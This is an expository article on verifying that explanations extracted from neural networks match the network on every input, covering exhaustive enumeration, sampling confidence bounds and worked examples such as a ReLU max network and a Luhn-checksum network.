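# Checking that an extracted explanation matches a neural network on every input

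## Stating exactly what is supposed to match

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by repeated simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, usually come from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down a method for the network to follow, so a trained network comes with no account of how it reaches its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover one. They take a network apart and extract an *explanation*, which is a program, circuit or algorithm proposed as a description of what the network computes.

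Suppose an engineer reads a three-line program instead of a network's thousands of weights, and approves the network because the program looks harmless. The approval has no basis on any input where the program and the network disagree. Researchers mostly test explanations on samples of inputs, which leaves the other inputs unchecked. Checking every input is sometimes possible, but someone must first state exactly what has to agree with what, and "the network computes X" is too vague to do that.

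### A network small enough to check by hand

In the simplest common networks, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a non-linear function to each sum (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Differential Verification*). The usual function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(5) = 5 and ReLU(−5) = 0. Without the change in slope at zero, any stack of layers would reduce to one linear formula, which cannot pick out the larger of two numbers.

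A single ReLU unit very nearly can. Take the network

f(x, y) = y + 0.992 · ReLU(x − y)

The unit computes how far x exceeds y, or zero if it does not, and the output adds 0.992 times that excess to y. Someone studying this network might well propose that it computes the larger of x and y, max(x, y). That explanation would be perfect if the weight were exactly 1, since y + (x − y) = x when x is larger and y + 0 = y when it is not, but training rarely produces a weight of exactly 1.

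Suppose x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, and a last step rounds the output to the nearest whole number. On the 2,080 pairs where x is at most y, the unit gives zero and the output is correctly y. On the other 2,016 pairs, the output before rounding falls short of x by 0.008 · (x − y). Rounding corrects this if the shortfall is below 0.5, which means x − y must be below 62.5. Only the pair (63, 0) has a larger difference. There the network computes 0.992 × 63 = 62.496, which rounds to 62 instead of 63. The nearest cases, (62, 0) and (63, 1), give 61.504 and 62.504 and round correctly. The explanation is therefore right on 4,095 pairs, and (63, 0) is its only *counterexample*, meaning an input in the stated range on which the network and the explanation disagree.

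### Programs, circuits and hypotheses

"The larger of x and y" is a stand-alone program, which anyone can run without the network. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts such programs from small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations mirror a transformer's own. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, the direct translation ran to 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced it to three, which count the characters and favour the one with the highest count. A program can also take other forms, such as a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work from the 1990s that used these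 automata to describe networks that read a sentence word by word.

A circuit, by contrast, is a piece of the network itself. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) treats the network as a graph of components and connections and defines a circuit as any subgraph of it. Running a circuit alone means holding every component outside it at a constant value, which is called *patching*. In the two-input network, one could patch the ReLU unit to zero and keep only the connection that carries y. That circuit outputs y, so it agrees with the full network only on the 2,080 pairs where x is at most y.

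The most ambitious form is a hypothesis that maps the network's activations, the values its units take on a given input, to the steps of an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a network that also computes a maximum. It has three units, ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x + y), and outputs half their sum. The proposed algorithm finds which number is larger and then copies it. The hypothesis locates this comparison in the units ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x), at most one of which is positive on any input. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes such explanations as a "what", the algorithm, joined to a "where", its location in the network. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis as a prediction about which activations one can replace with values from other inputs without changing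 the behaviour.

### The four parts of a claim

Whatever its form, an explanation becomes checkable only when its proponent has settled four things: (i) the *domain*, the set of inputs over which the match is supposed to hold; (ii) the *matching relation*, which defines agreement on one input; (iii) the quantifier, which may be every input, some proportion of inputs, or an average; and (iv) whether only the outputs must agree or the internal steps as well. A claim about outputs on every input has the form

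for all x in D, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ

D is the domain, and x is one whole input, which in the two-input network is a pair of numbers. The network outputs f(x), and the explanation outputs g(x). The bars stand for the distance between these outputs, which is the size of their difference when each is a single number. For outputs that are lists, the distance is some agreed measure, such as the largest difference in any position. The tolerance is δ (delta), and δ = 0 requires the outputs to be equal. The quantifier "for all" means the condition must hold for every input in D.

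For the two-input network and the explanation max(x, y), small changes to the parts of a false claim can make it true.

| Domain for x and y | What has to hold | Quantifier | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole numbers 0 to 63 | equal after rounding | every pair | false, at (63, 0) |
| whole numbers 0 to 62 | equal after rounding | every pair | true |
| whole numbers 0 to 63 | equal without rounding | every pair | false, on 2,016 pairs |
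| whole numbers 0 to 63 | equal after rounding | at least 99.9% of pairs | true |
| whole numbers 0 to 63 | unrounded gap of at most 0.1 | average over all pairs | true, the average is 0.085 |
| real numbers 0 to 63 | unrounded gap below 0.5 | every pair | false, where x − y is at least 62.5 |
| real numbers 0 to 63 | unrounded gap below 0.51 | every pair | true, the largest gap is 0.504 |

The domain is the easiest thing to leave unstated, because it seems obvious. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) lists a domain for each of the small networks it studies, whose weights a language model wrote directly from a plain-language specification, without training. For a network that gives the day of the week, the domain is all dates from 1600 to 2399. For one that detects check in chess, it is boards with at most one piece per square, exactly one white king, and kings that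 are not adjacent. For one that finds genes, it is DNA strings of every length, so the domain is infinite. Outside its domain, a network still produces an answer, with no sign that anything is wrong. The calendar network returns a weekday for a date that does not exist, and a chemistry network reports zero hydrogen atoms for an atom with too many bonds.

Teuber and colleagues define two commonly used matching relations for a pair of networks, and the definitions stay the same if an explanation replaces one of the networks. Under ε-equivalence, the outputs must differ by less than a tolerance ε (epsilon). Under top-1 equivalence, which suits networks that score several possible answers, the highest-scoring answer must be the same. Neither relation implies the other. Scores of 0.50 and 0.49 for two answers are very close to scores of 0.49 and 0.50, but the top answer differs. Scores of 10 and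 0 have the same top answer as scores of 1 and 0, but they are far apart.

The definition must also state whether a difference equal to the tolerance counts as a match. Teuber and colleagues require the difference to be strictly below the tolerance, whereas Hadad and colleagues also allow equality. For the two-input network on real numbers, the gap is 0.5 exactly where x − y = 62.5, so those pairs fail under the strict definition and pass under the other. The strict definition suits rounding better, because a value halfway between two whole numbers may round up or down depending on the rounding rule. Under the strict definition, the pairs that fail are those with x − y of at least 62.5. These pairs form a small triangle in one corner of the square of inputs. The triangle contains infinitely many points but covers only about 1/32,000 of the square's area.

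The quantifier, which sets how many inputs must match, is the part of a published claim that casual readers misread most. Huang and colleagues count a program as faithful when its "match accuracy" is at least 90% on random inputs of length up to 150. An input counts as a match only if the program and the transformer pick the same most probable next symbol at every position that counted in training. This is a strict test for each input, but up to one input in ten may fail it. The standard is reasonable for deciding whether a transformer has learned roughly the same algorithm as the program, but it doesn't guarantee a match on any particular input.

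Unlike a claim about every input, a proportion or an average also depends on how often each input occurs. Geiger and colleagues include this in their general measure of approximate agreement, which lets the user choose a similarity measure, a probability distribution over the cases to test, and a statistic that summarizes the results as one number. If that statistic is the average, it can hide a rare large error among many small ones. Geiger and colleagues note that other researchers have used the maximum distance instead, and a bound on the maximum is again a claim about every case.

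### Equal outputs and equal mechanism

Quicksort and mergesort are two standard ways to sort a list. Given 3, 1, 4, 2, quicksort picks an element, say 3, separates the smaller numbers 1 and 2 from the larger number 4, sorts each group and joins the pieces. Mergesort cuts the list into 3, 1 and 4, 2, sorts the halves into 1, 3 and 2, 4, and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front elements. Both return 1, 2, 3, 4, and their outputs are the same for every other list. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) uses this pair to distinguish programs, algorithms and functions. Many programs implement mergesort, and several algorithms compute the function "sort". A check that only compares outputs, however thorough, can prove that a network computes this function but not whether it does so by merging.

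Networks that are similarly accurate on a task can compute their answers in different ways. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They built 100 transformers from each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. Accuracy alone could not distinguish the sorting networks from the counting networks, but comparing their internal activations did. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, the sorting networks averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting networks.

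Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise relation captures the phrase "the same algorithm". If they are right, requiring a network and its explanation to run the same algorithm is not an exact criterion. One of their examples is Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, which can use either division or repeated subtraction. People can reasonably disagree on whether these are one algorithm or two, and the difference disappears on a machine that divides by repeated subtraction. Anyone who claims that a network and its explanation agree internally therefore has to specify which activations correspond to which step, and what should happen to the output when those activations change. The theory of causal abstraction provides a language for doing so.

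Even when the required match is stated exactly, more than one explanation can satisfy it. Hadad and colleagues construct a toy network of six components whose output always equals its second input, b. One circuit in it is a single component that copies b. Another avoids that component and computes a XOR (a XOR b), which equals b, where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Both circuits are correct on all four inputs. Méloux and colleagues enumerated the circuits in a trained network with two hidden layers of three units that computes XOR. They found 85 that reproduced the function without error, and each could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways.

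The problem also occurs outside toy examples built to display it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two published accounts of the same model on the same algorithmic task that contradict each other. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. But someone who wants to know how the network works can't treat a passed test of internal agreement as proof of a hypothesis, because rival hypotheses may pass too.

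### The network and its task

An explanation can match a network that gets its task wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a calendar network that at first gave a weekday one day off for every date, because the language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5. "The day of the week" described the task correctly but did not match the network on any date. "The day of the week, shifted by one" would have matched it on every date, even though the network's answers were all wrong. Once the researchers corrected the constant, they could prove the network exact on its whole domain.

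Mistakes of this kind are harder to notice when they are rare. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) describes a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but it misclassified 25.net, which has no @ sign. It would therefore be wrong to say that the network accepts exactly the email addresses, even though that was the task it was trained on.

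If the two-input network was meant to compute a maximum, then its explanation and its task are the same function, and we can fix the disagreement at (63, 0) by changing either the network or the explanation. We can set the network's weight to 1, or we can change the explanation to something like "y plus 0.992 times the excess of x over y, rounded", which matches on every input but is hardly simpler than the network it describes. A check can show where the two disagree, but which one is wrong depends on what the people involved wanted.

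### What a checker needs before it starts

The program that checks the claim must be able to run both the network and the explanation. The network's specification must include its arithmetic as well as its weights, because real hardware rounds intermediate results. The explanation must be code that returns an answer for every input in the domain, in a form comparable with the network's output; an English sentence or a circuit diagram is not enough. The domain must be defined by a precise test that any candidate input passes or fails, so a test for "valid dates" must include the leap-year rule. The matching relation must specify its tolerance, its inequality sign and a rule for ties. A claim about a proportion or an average also needs a distribution over inputs, and a claim about internal steps needs the full map from activations to steps.

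Part of this handover now has a standard format, VNN-LIB, the language in which many tools that prove properties of networks receive their questions. Its older version could not express a property that involves several networks, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report on the yearly contest between such tools. One way to work within a single network is to join the network and its circuit into one model with a shared input, as Hadad and colleagues do. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) sets out the new version, which allows several networks in one question and gives access to their hidden layers, so a question can include both the original network and an explanation written as a second network.

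For the two-input network, the full statement is that f(x, y), rounded to the nearest whole number, equals the explanation, max(x, y), for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 63. Here f keeps its weight of 0.992 and is computed in exact arithmetic. The network and the explanation may differ in their internal steps.

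## Running every input when the domain is finite

If the domain is finite, a checker can settle the claim by trying every input. The procedure takes five steps:

1. Write code that generates every valid input.
2. Work out separately how many valid inputs there are, and confirm that the code generates exactly that many.
3. Time a small batch and multiply, to see whether the full run is affordable.
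4. Run the network and the explanation on each input and apply the matching relation.
5. Record every disagreement, because the pattern often points to the cause.

For the two-input network, two nested loops generate the pairs, which should number 64 × 64 = 4,096, and a laptop checks them in a fraction of a second. The network and the explanation disagree only on the counterexample (63, 0). This refutes the claim that they match on every input, but the run also proves that they agree on every other pair.

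A separate count of the inputs catches a generator that skips inputs or adds invalid ones. The dates from 1600 to 2399 span two 400-year calendar cycles of 146,097 days each, so a full check of a calendar network takes 292,194 runs. A loop that wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year produces 292,200 dates.

Ties need the same care. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked that a tic-tac-toe network never loses. In 33 of 694 positions, the network gives more than one move the top score. They followed every tied move, and the network lost none of the resulting 1,264 games. If they had always picked the first tied move, their result would have held only for that way of breaking ties.

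### How quickly the number of inputs grows

In modular addition, a common test problem in mechanistic interpretability, the network receives two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. With p = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 inputs, so running them all is trivial. Text, which language models process in units called tokens, is much harder. With a vocabulary of 64 tokens, there are about 16.8 million four-token inputs and about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ eight-token inputs. At a million runs per second, the four-token domain takes 17 seconds and the eight-token domain nearly nine years. Faster hardware helps little, since a computer 64 times as fast can handle only one more token in the same time.

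Real-valued inputs cannot be enumerated, but engineers can sometimes make the domain finite by altering the network. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) does this for ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. It adds a layer that rounds each input to a grid, then enumerates the grid. The result holds for the network with the rounding layer, so the aircraft has to use that version. If the two-input network had such a layer, every pair of real inputs from 0 to 63 would round to one of the same 4,096 pairs, and the failure at (63, 0) would occur on every real pair that rounds to (63, 0).

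### Covering many inputs with one run

When several inputs are guaranteed to give the same result, checking one of them is enough. In the two-input network, let d be the unit's output, ReLU(x − y). The larger of x and y is always y + d, while the network computes y + 0.992d and rounds it. Since y is a whole number, it doesn't affect the rounding, so the network and the explanation agree exactly when 0.992d rounds to d. Because d has only 64 possible values, 64 checks cover all 4,096 input pairs. The check fails at d = 63, which occurs only for the pair (63, 0).

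Symmetry can also reduce the number of pairs to test, but only if the network has the same symmetry as max(x, y). Swapping x and y doesn't change max(x, y), but it does change this network's output. All 2,080 pairs where x is at most y pass, so testing only those would miss the one counterexample, where x is greater than y. The three-unit network from the causal abstraction literature does have the symmetry, because a swap exchanges ReLU(x − y) with ReLU(y − x), which have equal weights, and leaves ReLU(x + y) unchanged.

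Bhattacharjee and colleagues apply such reductions to much larger domains. Of the 15 networks that a language model wrote for them, they certified 12 as exact, one of these after the correction to the calendar constant. A thirteenth computes income tax to within $1.90, and the remaining two do tasks with no exact answer, such as decoding a noisy signal. Nobody extracted an explanation from these networks. The specification came first and takes the explanation's place in the comparison, but the check is the same. Six of the exact networks have finite domains that show the range of sizes:

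| Network | Domain | Inputs | What the check goes through | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals | 1 to 3,999 | 3,999 | every input | 0.2 s |
| Day of the week | dates 1600 to 2399 | 292,194 | every input | 8 s |
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 5 operations on all pairs of 8-bit numbers | 327,680 | every input | 4.5 s |
| Routing table | 32-bit addresses | 4.3 billion | 1,048,576 patterns | 23 s |
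| Luhn checksum | 16-digit strings | 10¹⁶ | 145 states | 0.1 s |
| Sudoku validity | filled grids | about 2 × 10⁷⁷ | each weight, against a template | under 1 s |

The routing network maps each internet-style address to an exit port. An address has 32 bits, but all the weights on 12 of them are exactly zero, so those bits cannot affect the output. The routing table ignores the same 12 bits, because none of its routes specifies more than the first 20. Each of the 2²⁰ patterns of the remaining bits therefore stands for 4,096 addresses, only one of which needs to be tested. This reduction would be invalid if the table used any of the 12 bits, even though the network ignores them.

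Checking the Sudoku network takes fewer cases because its independent parts can be treated separately. The network has 243 hidden units, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. A unit's output depends only on how often its digit occurs among nine cells, so there are ten cases, from zero to nine occurrences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared every weight with a template and proved by a counting argument that any network matching the template is correct.

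### The Luhn checksum, digit by digit

The Luhn checksum catches mistyped card numbers. It doubles every other digit of a 16-digit number, starting with the first, and adds the digits of any two-digit result, so 8 becomes 16 and then 7. The number is valid if the sum of these results and the unchanged digits is a multiple of 10. In 4111 1111 1111 1111, the leading 4 contributes 8, the seven other doubled digits contribute 2 each, and the eight unchanged digits contribute 1 each. The total is 30, so the number is valid.

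The network has 160 inputs, ten for each position, and a 1 in one of the ten marks the digit. These inputs feed 192 hidden units, which feed two outputs, "valid" and "invalid". The language model gave the same input weights to every hidden unit it used. Each weight is the amount that a particular digit in a particular position adds to a total, S. These units therefore all compute the same S and differ only in the constant they add to it. Two strings with the same S produce identical hidden activations and outputs.

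The check builds up the possible values of S one digit at a time:

1. Before any digit, S is 0, which is one state.
2. The first digit contributes a number from 0 to 9, which gives ten states.
3. The second digit also contributes 0 to 9. There are now 100 two-digit strings, but S can only lie between 0 and 18, so they merge into 19 states. Ten different strings share the state S = 9, for example.
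4. Each further digit adds nine states. After 16 digits, S lies between 0 and 144, which makes 145 states.
5. For each of the 145 states, compute the network's output and compare it with the rule. The output must be "valid" for 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 140, and "invalid" for the other 130 values.

Building the states takes 10,960 additions (ten times the number of states before each digit, summed over the 16 digits). At the speed of the arithmetic unit's check, about 73,000 inputs per second, running all 10¹⁶ strings would take more than 4,000 years.

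For each partial string, the checker stores the running totals of all the hidden units and the remainder that the Luhn rule needs. It merges two partial strings only when all these values are equal, so it doesn't rely on the assumption that only S matters. If the language model had made a mistake in a weight, the checker would have ended up with more states or a wrong output, so it could not have passed the network by accident.

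### Why these are favourable cases

If training had produced the Luhn weights, each contribution would be slightly off, like the 0.992 in the two-input network, by an amount that varied with the position and the hidden unit. A contribution of 3 might be 3.004 in one place and 2.997 in another. Partial strings that had shared a total would now have different totals, so hardly any would merge, and the number of states would climb back towards 10¹⁶. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly say that their checks take little computation because written networks have few active units and use small whole numbers or short binary fractions as weights. Such weights also make it easier to extend the proofs, which use exact arithmetic, to the float32 arithmetic in which the networks run.

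The favourable conditions can at least be repeated. In a further test, fresh sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote networks for 30 new specifications with randomly chosen details, such as check-digit schemes with up to 10¹⁴ possible strings. The checks certified 25 of the first submissions as exact. The other five were for tax schedules and were off by at most 11 cents at every whole dollar up to $2 million.

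The most impressive example has no trained network to compare. When the researchers trained the same architecture on over ten million card numbers, it stayed at chance, with 49% to 51% correct. Training succeeded on Sudoku, with no errors on any kind of grid they tested. But the trained Sudoku network's weights don't follow a template, so they can't be checked against one, and the only evidence that the network is correct is its test results.

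### Trained networks and full enumeration

A trained network with a small domain can be checked by running every input, whatever its weights. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113 and tested it on all the others, which together cover the domain. They report an average loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ on the test pairs, which is too small for even one answer to be wrong. The loss on one input is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. If the network ranks another answer first, q is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least 0.69. A single error among roughly 8,900 test pairs would therefore raise the average to at least about 8 × 10⁻⁵, over 300 times the reported figure. The network is therefore right on every test pair, and its accuracy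 on the training pairs had already reached 100%.

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues extracted represents numbers as angles and adds them. It then scores each candidate answer c by summing five cosines, which all peak when c is the correct remainder. When they replaced the network's scores with this formula's, the average loss fell to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. That average is too low for the formula's top answer to be wrong on any test pair. The network is also right on every test pair, so their top answers always match there. Their scores match less closely, with the formula accounting for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

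Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, deliberately ran an exhaustive check. They studied transformers with a restricted design that lets a researcher convert the trained network into Python code. One task was to label each value in a sequence with the number of times it occurs. A model with a perfect score on sampled tests answered "six" for seven copies of the same symbol, because its list of possible answers stopped at six. The researchers then ran another model of the same size on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values from six symbols. It was wrong on 42 of them, about one in 8,000, and all 42 contained a value that occurs six or seven times. Such sequences were rare or missing in the training data. After the researchers added more of them and retrained, all five models were right on every sequence of up to seven values, but the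 check did not cover longer sequences.

Those runs compared the network with the task, not with the extracted code. During training, these networks blend several options at each step, but the code has to pick one. Lee and colleagues found that an addition model partway through training got 90.50% of complete answers right, while the code extracted from it got 14.16%.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that extracts programs automatically but leaves the same comparison unfinished. MIPS trains a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. It then simplifies the weights, groups the hidden states into clusters, interprets the clusters as bits or whole numbers, and searches for short formulas that reproduce the step from one state to the next.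 For binary addition, it found four clusters, which encode two bits: the current output digit and the carry. The resulting program uses the method taught in school. MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks.

Michaud and colleagues did not test their networks exhaustively. They tested each network on batches of 65,536 samples and accepted it if any of five training runs scored 100% on any test batch. Two ten-bit numbers can form 1,048,576 different inputs, so one batch covers at most a sixteenth of the domain for addition. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the extracted program adds every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly, but the proof does not cover the network. Running the network on every input, which would take sixteen batches without repeats, would have shown whether it matches the program on the whole domain.

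Larger models can also be checked on every input if the domain is a fixed list of prompts. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, compared a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2, an early language model, with a short symbolic program that decides whether the next token should be a single or a double quotation mark. The two agreed on all 1,280 prompts in the domain, and Somani notes that brute force is enough for this kind of claim on a finite domain. Finding a circuit that passed was harder. Small circuits from the original model were repeatedly almost exact but failed on prompts outside the data used to find them, and for a related task with brackets, only a circuit with all 144 attention heads was exact. Somani therefore replaced attention heads with programs and tuned only the weights attached to those programs. The result applies to this rebuilt model and only to the 1,280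 prompts, since there is a known counterexample just outside them.

### What a full pass proves

A full run without disagreements proves that the outputs of the network and the explanation match on every input in the finite domain, not just on average or with high probability. No stronger claim about outputs is possible for such a domain. Anyone who has the weights, the code and the definition of the domain can repeat the run. It proves nothing about inputs outside the domain, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues pair most of their networks with a quick test for the caller to apply first, such as validating the date or counting the filled cells of a Sudoku grid.

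A full pass also doesn't show how the network gets its answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition with p = 59, which has 3,481 inputs, and found two methods among networks with perfect accuracy. Both methods place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" method adds the two angles, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The "pizza" method takes the midpoint between the two positions. For all pairs whose sums have the same remainder, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. If the two positions are almost opposite each other, the midpoint falls close to the centre, where the lines are hard to tell apart, and the score of the correct answer drops.

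A stricter matching relation can detect this difference without any new inputs. Zhong and colleagues reduced a network to one of its circles and compared all 59³ = 205,379 scores with the formula for each method. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation and the clock formula for about 75%. This is good evidence that the network doesn't use the clock method, but a formula that fits the scores still only describes outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that exhaustive enumeration, which Zhong and colleagues also used to describe part of the network, gives little insight and becomes infeasible for larger inputs.

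Researchers also disagree on whether these are two algorithms or one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the networks all implement one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. Running the 3,481 pairs again cannot settle this, because the networks in dispute all give the same answers.

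## Sampling and searching for disagreements

When a domain has too many inputs to test them all, a checker can still test some of them. Testing randomly drawn inputs lets the checker estimate how often the network and the explanation disagree. Testing inputs where a disagreement looks likely can refute the explanation sooner, but it doesn't provide that estimate. We already know that the two-input network's only counterexample is (63, 0), so we can work out how well each approach finds it.

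### What a clean run shows

Suppose the network and the explanation disagree on a fraction p of the inputs. A random draw then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually discard every value of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

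If all n sampled inputs pass, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The 95% means that, whatever the true rate is, at most one run of tests in 20 will produce a limit that is too low. It is not the probability that the explanation is right.

For the two-input network, 1,000 random draws without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, or 12 of the 4,096 pairs. That bound is correct, since only (63, 0) fails, but the claim that the explanation matches the network on every pair is false. The probability that all 1,000 draws miss (63, 0) is (4,095/4,096)^1,000, or 78%. A 95% chance of drawing it takes 12,270 draws, three times as many runs as testing every pair once. Most of the waste comes from drawing the same pairs again, and without repeats 3,892 draws would be enough.

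Sampling makes more sense for a weaker claim on a larger domain, because the number of draws needed depends on the failure rate, not on the size of the domain. To support "at least 99.9% of inputs match", 2,995 draws with no disagreement are enough, whether the domain has a million inputs or 10¹⁶. For the 90% standard that Huang and colleagues apply to extracted programs, 29 such draws are enough.

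The limit holds only for the distribution the tester sampled from. Suppose the tester first picks a difference x − y between 0 and 63, all equally likely, and then picks a pair with that difference. Only (63, 0) has a difference of 63, so it now comes up once in 64 draws on average, and 191 draws have a 95% chance of including it. But this sampler never produces a pair with x below y, so finding no disagreements would give no evidence about those pairs.

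The calculation also assumes that the draws are independent and that nobody adjusts the explanation after seeing the test inputs. If researchers repair an explanation and rerun the same tests, passing shows only that the repair worked on those inputs. Choosing among candidates causes the same problem. Out of 100 explanations that are each wrong on 0.3% of inputs, about five will pass 1,000 draws by luck. A researcher who reports one of those five can't use the 3/n limit. Researchers can instead test on a fresh sample or use a stricter threshold, dividing the 5% by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, the stricter threshold raises the limit from 3/n to 7.6/n.

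*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates how easily a search finds spurious patterns when it isn't corrected for the number of comparisons. Its title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to emotional photographs in a dead salmon. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with a language model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. Some of the many components of its activations still have a statistically significant correlation with whether a film review is positive.

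### Counting failures and averaging errors

One failure refutes the claim that an explanation matches on every input, but a claim that it matches on a given proportion may still be true. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives limits on the failure rate in this case. If k of n draws fail, the upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% probability, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. With k = 0, the upper limit is given by the formula above. If 10,000 draws for the two-input network include the failing pair (63, 0) once, the limits are 0.0005% and 0.047%, and the true rate of 0.024% lies between them. The upper limit is below 0.1%, so the result supports the claim that at least 99.9% of pairs match. Each limit separately holds with 95% confidence. For 95% confidence in both together, the calculation uses 2.5% for each limit instead of 5%.

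Bhattacharjee and colleagues apply the upper limit to their 30 new specifications. All 30 networks passed a rule that tolerates tax errors of up to a dollar, which implies a success rate of at least 90.5%. Only 25 were certified exact, which lowers that bound to 68%. But the specifications came from four families, so they are hardly 30 independent draws, and the researchers recommend a separate limit for each family.

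A claim about average error needs a different bound. If the error on one input always lies between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

true average ≤ sample average + B · √(ln 20 / 2n)

In the two-input network, the unrounded gap is at most 0.504, so 1,000 draws leave a margin of 0.020. A sample average of 0.085 then supports a true average of at most 0.105, slightly above the claimed 0.1. About 1,800 draws with the same average would be enough to support the claim. The weak point is B, the limit on the largest possible error, because it must hold for every input and sampling cannot establish that.

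Some error measures have no maximum, so *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) bounds a percentile instead. A bound on the 99th percentile doesn't limit the error on the worst 1% of inputs. To get this bound, the tester takes a slightly higher percentile of the sampled errors, such as the 99.5th. With 1,049 independent draws, this value is at least as large as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. A simpler formula puts the probability at 1 − exp(−2nε²) or more, where n is the number of draws and ε is the difference between the two percentiles, here 0.005, but it requires 59,915 draws to guarantee the same 95%.

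### Why no sample can exclude a failure

Suppose a checker uses only a network's outputs, leaves at least one input u untested, and approves the network. A second network could give the same outputs everywhere except at u, where it is wrong. The checker would run the same tests on it, get the same outputs and wrongly approve it, so the checker is not sound. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help, because those results are the same for both networks. Choosing tests at random doesn't help either, because the same random choices lead to the same tests.

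The argument needs the second network to exist, and for whole-number inputs it is easy to build. Start with y + ReLU(x − y), which computes the maximum exactly, and add

ReLU(1 − |x − a| − |y − b|)

Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), adding this term takes only five more units. The term is 1 at the pair (a, b). At any other pair of whole numbers, x differs from a or y differs from b by at least 1, so the term is zero. The new network is therefore wrong at (a, b) and right on the other 4,095 pairs. Such a network exists for each pair, and it will pass any test that skips that pair. On real-valued inputs, multiplying the two distances by a large constant makes the spike narrow enough to fit between the points of any finite test set.

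Training may be unlikely to produce such an isolated error, but that is an assumption about the network that needs justification. Failures outside the tested region are much less unusual. One of the networks that a language model wrote for Bhattacharjee and colleagues computes shortest paths. It passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes. With edges of length 1 to 5, no distance in such a graph exceeds 995, and the network is wrong starting at a distance of 4,097.

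*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that a circuit can agree with the full model on a single test input yet differ greatly from it on others. Adding connections to the circuit may even bring it closer to the model overall while moving it further away on that input.

### Covering a continuous domain with a grid

A finite sample can bound the gap between network and explanation on every input if there is a known limit on how fast their outputs can change. Suppose the gap grows by at most L per unit of distance. If the gap at a tested point is e, then it is at most e + L · r at every point within distance r. Testing a grid of points whose neighbourhoods of radius r cover the domain therefore gives a bound for the whole domain.

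One example is the claim that the unrounded gap stays below 0.51 for all real x and y from 0 to 63. Distance here means the larger of the changes in x and y. When neither input changes by more than 1, the network's output and max(x, y) each change by at most 1, so the gap between them changes by at most 2, and L = 2. Because the true maximum of 0.504 is so close to 0.51, each test can cover only a square about 0.006 wide. Covering the full range takes about 10,400 points along each side, or 108 million in total.

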